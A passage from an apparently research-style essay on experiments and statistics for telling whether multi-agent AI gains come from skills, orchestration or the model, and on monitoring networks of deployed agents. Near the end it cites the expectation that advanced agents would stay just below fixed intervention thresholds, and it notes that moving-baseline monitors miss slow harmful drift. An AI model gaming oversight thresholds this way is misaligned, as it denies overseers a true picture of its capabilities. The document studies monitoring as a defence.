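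Skills also make the prompt longer, which might affect performance regardless of their content. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) controls for length and also removes individual components of the skills. A crossed experiment could control for length by adding text that contains no new know-how to the "old skills" versions.

### Equal computation

The four versions should have equal budgets, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the count has to include every agent's tokens.

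METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two ways to compare agents whose costs differ. The first compares their scores at a fixed level of spending. The second compares the spending each needs to reach a fixed score, which is easy to interpret but gives no finite number for an agent that never reaches it.

Testing at a single compute budget can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that modest limits on computation understated what agents could do on cybersecurity tasks. If a collective needs its first 50,000 tokens to plan and divide the work, it will look useless with a limit of 60,000 but may not with a limit of a million. The four versions should therefore run at several budgets.

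*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lacks this control. A small change to an agent's instructions raised its average score in all four configurations of ARC-AGI-3, a test based on unfamiliar games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test. The new version also used more tokens, and the paper leaves open whether the agent made better use of its information or simply did more reasoning.

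A collective should also compete with many independent attempts by one agent. Suppose the new orchestration in the worked example uses four times as much computation as a single agent that succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent makes four independent attempts at each task, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

The baseline result nearly matches what the collective achieved with new skills and new orchestration together. Without this baseline, the laboratory might credit the division of labour for a gain that repetition could have produced.

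As with the Navier–Stokes agents, real attempts would be less independent than this, and someone would have to find the successful one. The single agent should have the same way of checking answers as the collective, such as a set of tests or a majority vote, and no access to the answer key.

### Several models

A result found with one model may not hold for another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three kinds of agent software on five models, using 139 questions from the GAIA test of general assistants. The first kind ran the model in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third used separate roles for planning, acting and rating the work.

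On the harder questions, the choice of software changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points, or 14 if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only six. Opus also gained more from the structured designs on these questions than the two smaller Claude models did, whereas Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their software. This is evidence that better models don't always make orchestration less important.

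This result is weaker evidence for orchestration than it looks. The simple loop had a web browser, while the two structured programs had web search and a text editor instead, so a gap between the simple loop and either of them could come from the tools, the orchestration or both. Opus's largest gap was between the simple loop and a structured program. Only the comparison between the two structured programs kept the tools fixed.

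*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) uses a larger sample, with 200 problems each in programming, chess and mathematics, and compares orchestration with a carefully optimised prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The average difference between the two methods was statistically significant in programming and mathematics but not in chess, and it varied significantly between models in all three areas. It had no detectable relationship with problem difficulty, which fits poorly with the idea that teams stop helping once a task becomes easy enough.

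The ranking of models can also change with the agent software. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the model within the same software moved scores on long coding tasks by 2.5 to 5 points. In six of nine comparisons, which of two models scored higher depended on the software. With differences this small, a few tasks could reverse a ranking. The models were also close in ability, so the experiment can't show that software generally matters more than the model.

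A crossed experiment should therefore include at least one much weaker and one much stronger model. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* takes a similar approach with 64 combinations of model, skill and agent software. Interactions between these factors appeared in only a minority of the matched comparisons, but they were regular enough to show that the factors' effects don't simply add up.

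### Expressing a gain as training computation

The model can be put on the same scale as skills and orchestration. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores 50% with an improvement and less without it. If a model without the improvement needs training computation C′ to score 50%, then

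compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means the improvement raises performance on that test as much as five times the training computation would. Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

One of their examples is LATS, an agent program that explores a tree of possible actions. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better on a programming test than GPT-4 with a basic prompt. GPT-4 was trained with about ten times as much computation, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least 10. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation on each problem, which this measure doesn't count. In another example, a small coding model that generated a thousand times as many candidate programs beat a model trained with about a hundred times as much computation. Repeated sampling alone can therefore produce a large compute-equivalent gain.

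In the worked example, suppose that ten times as much training computation would add 15 points. The gains are then as follows:

| Change | Points | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| New skills alone | 10 | 10^(10/15) ≈ 4.6 |
| New orchestration alone | 5 | 10^(5/15) ≈ 2.2 |
| Both | 40 | 10^(40/15) ≈ 460 |

Multiplying the separate gains gives only 10, so the interaction multiplies the gain by another 46. These figures depend heavily on how much extra training is assumed to raise the score. If ten times the training computation added 20 points instead of 15, the gain from both changes would fall from 460 to 100. A gain can also be large because more training barely helps on the test, even if the improvement is not especially good.

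The measure doesn't work for many agent tasks, because a model without tools can't do them however much it has been trained. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. The gain may still change with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of training computation, so any single figure needs a stated reference point.

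Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made a newer, price-based estimate for agent software by analysing 18 models on a public leaderboard that records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose program to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving is worth roughly two years of progress.

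That is the top of the range, and the general-purpose program may have been a poor one. More importantly, the programs differ in their tools, written skills, memory and how they call other models. Gundlach and colleagues could not separate these components, so their estimate is for skills and orchestration together.

### Rereading AgentOrchestra

Published systems often include ablations, which are tests with some parts removed. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrchestra*, describe a team with a central planner and several specialists (it is a different system from AOrchestra). They added the specialists one after another and measured the score on GAIA's 301 test questions:

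| Team | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 36.5 |
| Web researcher added | 57.1 |
| Browser agent added | 72.8 |
| Document analyser added | 79.1 |
| Tool maker added | 89.0 |

A specialist counts as a skill from the planner's position, so this looks like growth by the skill pathway. The planner stayed in place while the team gained 52.5 points in four steps of 6 to 21 points each. This result is good evidence that a planner without specialists is not enough.

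The experiment can't show how much the planner contributed, because every version had one. The obvious missing test is to give a single agent all the specialists' tools and the same total budget. If that agent also scored 89%, the gain would come from the tools, but if it scored 60%, much of the gain would come from the division of labour.

The gain from each step is also uncertain. The table covers one of 24 possible orders and five of 16 possible combinations. The document analyser might have added far more than six points if it had come before the web researcher. The browser agent ran on different models from the rest of the team, so adding it changed the models as well as the skills. Larger teams could also use more computation.

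The tool maker wrote more than 50 tools during the tests, and 30% of them were reused in later tasks. Emptying the library after every question would have shown whether this accumulation mattered. If the score had still been 89%, the benefit would have come from making tools on demand rather than from building up a library.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also compared the basic system with one that improves itself during the tests. The basic system scored 89.7% on 165 validation questions, and the self-improving one scored 93.3%. Self-improvement could change prompts, agents' code, tools and saved solutions, so this comparison mixes the skill and orchestration pathways. They also tested the document analyser alone, and self-improvement still raised its score on a science test by between 2 and 10 points with each of five models. Better teamwork can't explain those gains, because only one agent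 was involved.

### How many tasks are enough

The improvement from 89.7% to 93.3% amounts to six questions, which raises the problem of sample size. If a collective succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 20 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 28% to 72%.

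Detecting a difference d between two versions requires about

n = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

tasks per version, if each version gets its own random sample. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At a success rate near 50%, a difference of five points requires about 1,570 tasks per version. Many agent benchmarks have between 50 and 500.

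Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. *The Regression Tax* (2026) sorts tasks into four groups: those an agent passes only with skills (gains), those it passes only without them (regressions), those it passes both times, and those it fails both times. The net effect is gains minus regressions, and tasks with the same result both times no longer add noise to the comparison. Detecting a net effect of five percentage points takes about 460 tasks if there are gains on 10% of tasks and regressions on 5%, but about 1,400 if there are gains on 25% and regressions on 20%.

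Papers should therefore report gains and regressions separately. AgentOrchestra's improvement of six questions could come from six gains and no regressions, which would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.03), or from ten gains and four regressions, which would not be unusual (p = 0.18).

Running every task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it doesn't make the set of tasks more representative. Three attempts at each of 86 questions are not 258 independent observations, so Starace correctly kept all attempts at a question together when estimating the uncertainty.

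Detecting an interaction takes more data than a simple comparison because the estimate combines the errors of four scores instead of two. With independent samples, a five-point interaction takes about 3,140 tasks in each of the four versions, which is four times as many runs in total as a simple comparison needs to detect a five-point difference. An interaction half that size takes 16 times as many runs as the same simple comparison.

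About 100 tasks per version are enough to detect the 25-point interaction in the worked example. With 20 tasks per version, the standard error would be 20 points, too large to distinguish the interaction from zero. A small laboratory can therefore look for large interactions, but a statistically insignificant result wouldn't show that skills and orchestration work independently.

### What each position predicts

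The three positions predict different results for these experiments, provided all versions use the same amount of computation. A large interaction between skills and orchestration would count against any simple form of either view, because neither change alone could explain the gain. The answer may differ by kind of task, so it makes sense to apply the table to each kind separately.

| Experiment | If skills matter most | If orchestration matters most | If the model matters most |
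|---|---|---|---|
| New skills, old orchestration | Most of the gain appears | Little changes | Little changes |
| Old skills, new orchestration | Little changes | Most of the gain appears | Little changes |
| New model, old skills and orchestration | A small gain | A small gain | A larger gain than from new skills and orchestration together |
| Many attempts by one agent with the old skills | Falls well short of the collective | Falls well short of the collective | Comes close to the collective |
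| One agent with the whole new library | Comes close to the collective | Falls well short of the collective | Comes close to the collective, but does little better than with the old library |
| New library moved to another orchestrator | Most of its benefit remains | Its benefit depends heavily on the orchestrator | Its benefit is small under both orchestrators |
| New skills added in small batches | The score rises with most batches | The score barely rises until the orchestrator changes | The score barely rises |
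| Whole experiment repeated with a much better model | New skills still add about as much | New orchestration still adds about as much | Both gains shrink |

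## Detecting either pathway in networks of deployed agents

Nobody can run a crossed experiment on a network whose agents belong to thousands of owners, so observers have to work from records such as completed tasks, messages, release notes and computing bills. These records may be enough to tell the pathways apart if they are dated and cover skills, orchestration and models separately.

### Signs that a group can do more than its members

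Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs that people could use to recognise a patchwork AGI, and the same signs would help to track smaller gains. They describe each sign only briefly and don't detail how to measure it.

The most direct sign is that a group routinely solves tasks in many fields that none of its members can solve alone. A tester could give a fixed set of tasks to the group and to each member, with the same tools, and count the tasks that only the group completes. This requires access to every agent and many attempts by each. With too few attempts, the tester would miss tasks that a member completes only occasionally and wrongly credit the group with a new ability.

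Tomašev and colleagues would also track how often new collaborations produce new abilities. If 200 new teams form in a month and six of them complete a kind of task that nobody in the network had completed before, the rate is 3%. The rate is more informative than the count because a growing network forms more teams, and some of them will succeed by luck. The observer needs a record of who worked with whom and a list of kinds of task drawn up in advance. Without the list, almost any result could pass for a new ability.

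Another sign is that part of the network becomes dense and stable, forming what is called an "intelligence core". For each week, an observer can draw a graph with agents as points and messages as links, then use a standard algorithm to find groups whose members mostly contact one another. Stability is the share of agents in either of two consecutive weeks' groups who are in both. If each group has 20 members and they share 16, the overlap is 16 out of 24 different agents, or 67%. The observer needs only a log of who contacted whom and how often, not the content of the messages.

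Finally, Tomašev and colleagues would look for sudden jumps in problem-solving ability, especially if the group is also gaining resources and coordinating more. This requires weekly test scores and records of computing use, spending and the number of tasks agents hand to one another. Seeing these changes together would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't reliably show the cause, since extra computation alone can raise scores. They add that general intelligence might emerge continuously, in which case tracking growth rates makes more sense than waiting for a threshold.

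### Looking for a core in a real network

Researchers have tried graph analysis on a large scale on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, which had over two million registered agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) drew a graph for each day, linking every agent to those whose posts it had commented on. They ranked the agents with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents respond to it. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day, so the network had no lasting leaders despite its size and activity.

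This is good evidence that a network can be large and busy without forming a stable core. It is not conclusive, because PageRank finds influential individuals and could miss a close group of equals. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) looks at small groups directly. It compares the real graph with random ones that keep each agent's number of links, and finds fewer connected groups of three than chance would produce. This comparison matters because very active agents will create some dense patches even if they choose their contacts at random.

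Agents on Moltbook mostly chat, so a network of agents that work together might look quite different. Density also doesn't imply ability, since a ring of agents that exchange spam would be dense and stable. An observer who finds a core should therefore test whether its members solve more together than equally good agents from elsewhere in the network.

### The trace each pathway should leave

| | New skills | New orchestration | New model |
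|---|---|---|---|
| Dated event | New or edited library entries | A software release or a change of rules | A model release |
| Tasks that improve | Those that use the new skills | Many kinds at once, if they need several agents | Many kinds at once, including those that one agent does alone |
| Number of skills | Rises before the gain | Flat | Flat |
| Messages between agents | Little change, apart from requests for the new skills | A different pattern from the release onwards | May change |
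| Agents tested alone | Better only at tasks that use the new skills | No better | Better at many tasks |

If the financial-report team gains a skill for reading insurance companies' filings, its reports on insurers should improve once the agents start using the skill, but its reports on banks should not. The observer should compare all insurance reports before and after that date, not only those where an agent loaded the skill, because agents may load it mainly for the cases that suit it.

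Now suppose Agent A starts sending every figure back for a second check. Messages per report increase, and reports on insurers, banks and retailers all improve in the same week, with no new skills. The observer also needs the edit history to rule out the skill pathway, since someone may have rewritten existing skills without changing their number. A better search function would raise the share of the library in use without adding any entries, but it still counts as orchestration.

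The skill trace has exceptions too, since a very general skill or a first connection to a public library can improve many tasks at once. A first connection would also cause a sudden rise in the skill count.

A new model is harder to distinguish from new orchestration. The best check is to test some agents alone, because a better model should still improve their results, whereas a better orchestrator should not. This check can fail if the new model has mainly learned to delegate. If so, the observer can compare groups that made different changes. Suppose that groups which adopted only the new model went from completing 40% of tasks to 47%, and groups which adopted both the new model and a new orchestrator went from 40% to 55%. The orchestrator seems to have added eight percentage points. This assumes that the groups were otherwise alike, which is doubtful, since firms that adopt everything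 early may also have better engineers. The comparison is impossible if every group makes both changes on the same day, which is a risk with joint releases such as Google's swarm command and Gemini 4 Carbon.

Orchestration may also change without any release. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models agents that do best when they take different roles, such as one going ahead while the other waits. Each agent has a visible record of its past behaviour, which others use to guess its role. The model multiplies four factors: how long the records last, how well agents can interpret them, how reliably the signals get through, and how strong the conventions about roles are. If the product exceeds one, small differences between agents reinforce themselves and grow into stable roles.

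These roles may appear one after another or in an avalanche. According to the model, we could predict which from how agents' records vary before the first role appears. That would be a valuable early warning, but it is only a theory so far. If the model is right, a sudden change in message patterns could be orchestration even when no release explains it.

### Finding the date of a change

To match a gain with a release, an observer has to know when the gain began. Weekly scores go up and down by chance, so a single good week proves little. The cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Each week, the observer calculates

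new total = old total + score − expected score − allowance

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The allowance stops very small deviations from building up. An alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen level.

Suppose a network normally completes 40% of its test tasks, the allowance is 1 point, and the alarm level is 8. If the network's score jumps to 46%, each week adds 46 − 40 − 1 = 5 points. If the score instead rises steadily by half a point a week, the first two weeks add nothing, and each later week adds more than the one before.

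| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total after a jump to 46% | 5 | 10 (alarm) | | | | | | |
| Total during a steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 10.5 (alarm) |

Both alarms correctly indicate that the score is no longer 40%, but only the alarm in week 2 follows a jump. An observer who thought the other alarm also followed a jump might credit the change to whatever orchestrator came out around week 8.

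The remedy is to model the trend first. If the observer expects the score to rise by half a point a week, a steady rise at that rate never moves the total above zero, while a jump of six points on top of the trend still triggers the alarm in week 2. But the estimate of the trend has to be accurate. If the observer expects 0.4 points a week and the true rate is 0.5, the alarm will sound in week 23 without any jump.

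Chance can also trigger alarms. With these settings and 100 fresh tasks a week, a network that never changes would trigger a false alarm about every three months on average. With 400 tasks a week, it would trigger one about every two years.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compare a fixed expected level with one updated from recent data. They simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A monitor that compared the agents with a fixed early period raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. A monitor that compared them with the previous 200 rounds mostly avoided these false alarms. It easily caught a fast change, but when one agent gradually began to give bad answers, it largely missed the problem because the rounds it used for comparison had changed too.

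Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can catch every slow, harmful change without also flagging some legitimate learning. Their result suggests that a monitor with a moving baseline will detect a sudden gain from orchestration but miss skills that accumulate over years. It makes sense to run one monitor with a fixed baseline to measure total growth and another with a moving baseline to find jumps.

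### Testing whether the agents themselves have changed

An observer also needs to know whether a group improved because its members changed. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) presents a test for this that doesn't require access to an agent's model or tools. The tester asks every agent the same questions on different dates, repeating each question several times. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, averages the repeats, and places every agent at every date on a map, where agents with similar answers are close together.

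An agent's position may shift only because its answers vary. To allow for this, the tester repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between two dates and checks how often the shuffled sets are as far apart as the real ones. In simulations with known changes, the test did almost as well as one that used information no real observer would have.

Bridgeford and Helm then applied it to 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each agent ran on the same small model, Ministral 8B, and could look up one politician's tweets up to a certain date. For 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, the agents answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on sweets, 25 times each. The COVID-19 pandemic should have affected the public-health answers most, and it did. These are the correlations between the size of a change and how close it came to the middle of the pandemic's first two years:

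| Questions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The three sets of questions are the most useful part of the design for telling the pathways apart. An observer could ask questions whose answers a new skill should change, questions on related subjects, and unrelated ones. A new skill should change mainly the first set of answers, while a new model should change all three. If a group's results improve but its members' individual answers stay the same, orchestration is the most likely explanation.

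The test detects changes in answers but can't show whether they improved or which component was responsible. Bridgeford and Helm could attribute the change to the tweets only because the model stayed the same. The test also flags 5–10% of unchanged agents, so it would raise 50 to 100 false alarms in a network of 1,000 unchanged agents. A version for whole groups needs fewer resources and keeps the false-alarm rate closer to the intended 5%. Both versions depend heavily on the choice of questions, and the evidence from real data covers one system and one event.

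### What public records show

A lot of data on skills is already public. *Agent Skills* (2026) covers 40,285 skills from the marketplace skills.sh, including when each first appeared and how often people had installed it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks 177,436 public agent tools over 16 months. Based on downloads, tools that act on the world, such as those that send emails or edit files, rose from an estimated 27% to 65% of use. The share of new tool packages that people wrote with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, which supports the premise that agents increasingly contribute to the stock of skills.

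Tracking public tools can also reveal new agent capabilities early. An unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same ability into their own products. However, Stein could see only downloads, not whether any agent used the tools.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured the growth of ClawHub, a registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. Of the skills listed in June, 63% dated from March and April, so a stock of skills can itself grow in a burst. The most popular tenth of the skills received 47% of downloads.

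A registry's history is also incomplete. About 7% of the skills that ClawHub listed in March had disappeared by June, so reconstructing its growth from the June listing alone will undercount the early skills. Similarly, Li and colleagues counted two million skills for SkillsBench but could download only about 767,000 of them in full.

Registries of agents are less reliable than registries of skills. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on public blockchains, along with other users' ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) links the listed agents to their claimed abilities and the feedback they have received, which would be useful for tracking a collective if the listings were reliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 listed agents and found that only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain,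 had a valid description and at least one contact address. Many of the rest were placeholders registered in bulk. Using the number of listed agents as the size of the network would therefore overstate it by a factor of about seven or more.

### What monitoring can miss

The most informative records are private. A company can log its own agents' messages and tool calls, but it can't see what happens after one of them hands a task to another company's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the infrastructure for analysing interaction graphs in open networks does not exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues propose standard logs that record prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment as well as outputs. Such logs would allow most of the comparisons described here, but only for agents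 whose owners agree to keep and share them.

Public sources can also disappear. During Xiong and Zhang's study, ClawHub's public file history went offline and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments. The researchers could continue only because they had saved copies.

Even complete logs can be misleading when agents are short-lived. Suppose an orchestrator creates a new document reader for every filing and deletes it when the job is done. The graph will show hundreds of short-lived agents and no stable core, although the same software does the same job every day. Conversely, 50 copies of one agent can look like a community of 50 different agents. An observer can reduce this problem by grouping agents by owner, software version and role before drawing the graph. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a permanent identity traceable to a legal owner, but Reid and colleagues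 point out that nobody has the authority to impose this on an open network.

Human help is another source of error, because a group may appear to have gained an ability when a person was helping it. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which agents were acting on their own from the timing of their posts. Moltbook's agents normally wake up at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. By this measure, 15% of the agents with enough posts to classify were acting on their own, 55% were under human influence, and the rest were unclear. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the time, but about 17,000 human accounts ran them all.

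A security breach provided a check on this method when it took Moltbook offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 37% overall, as we would expect if people were closely involved with these agents. The classification is still rough. It did not match features of the posts' content, such as advertising language, and a person can easily put an agent on a regular schedule.

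Monitoring also becomes less reliable once people or agents have a reason to influence the results. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Ratings on the ERC-8004 registries are an extreme case. Xiong and colleagues found that between 59% and 91% of the reviewers on each blockchain showed signs of coordinated fakery, and that a fake review typically cost less than six cents. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold that would trigger an intervention, so they recommend measures that change over time and that the agents can't see. However, outsiders can't check a secret measure. A compromise would be to publish each set of test tasks after retiring it.

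The test tasks need replacing eventually because other agents and their tools change, and a test that resembled real work in January may no longer do so in July. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, which could shift the scores even if capability hasn't changed. Running both sets side by side for a few weeks would show how far apart the scores are.

When groups install a new orchestrator at different times, their average score can rise gradually even if each group's score jumps. An observer can check for this by lining up each group's scores by its installation date instead of by the calendar. If each group's score rises in the week of its installation, the gradual rise in the average was made up of separate jumps. This check requires each group's installation date, which is usually in the private logs.
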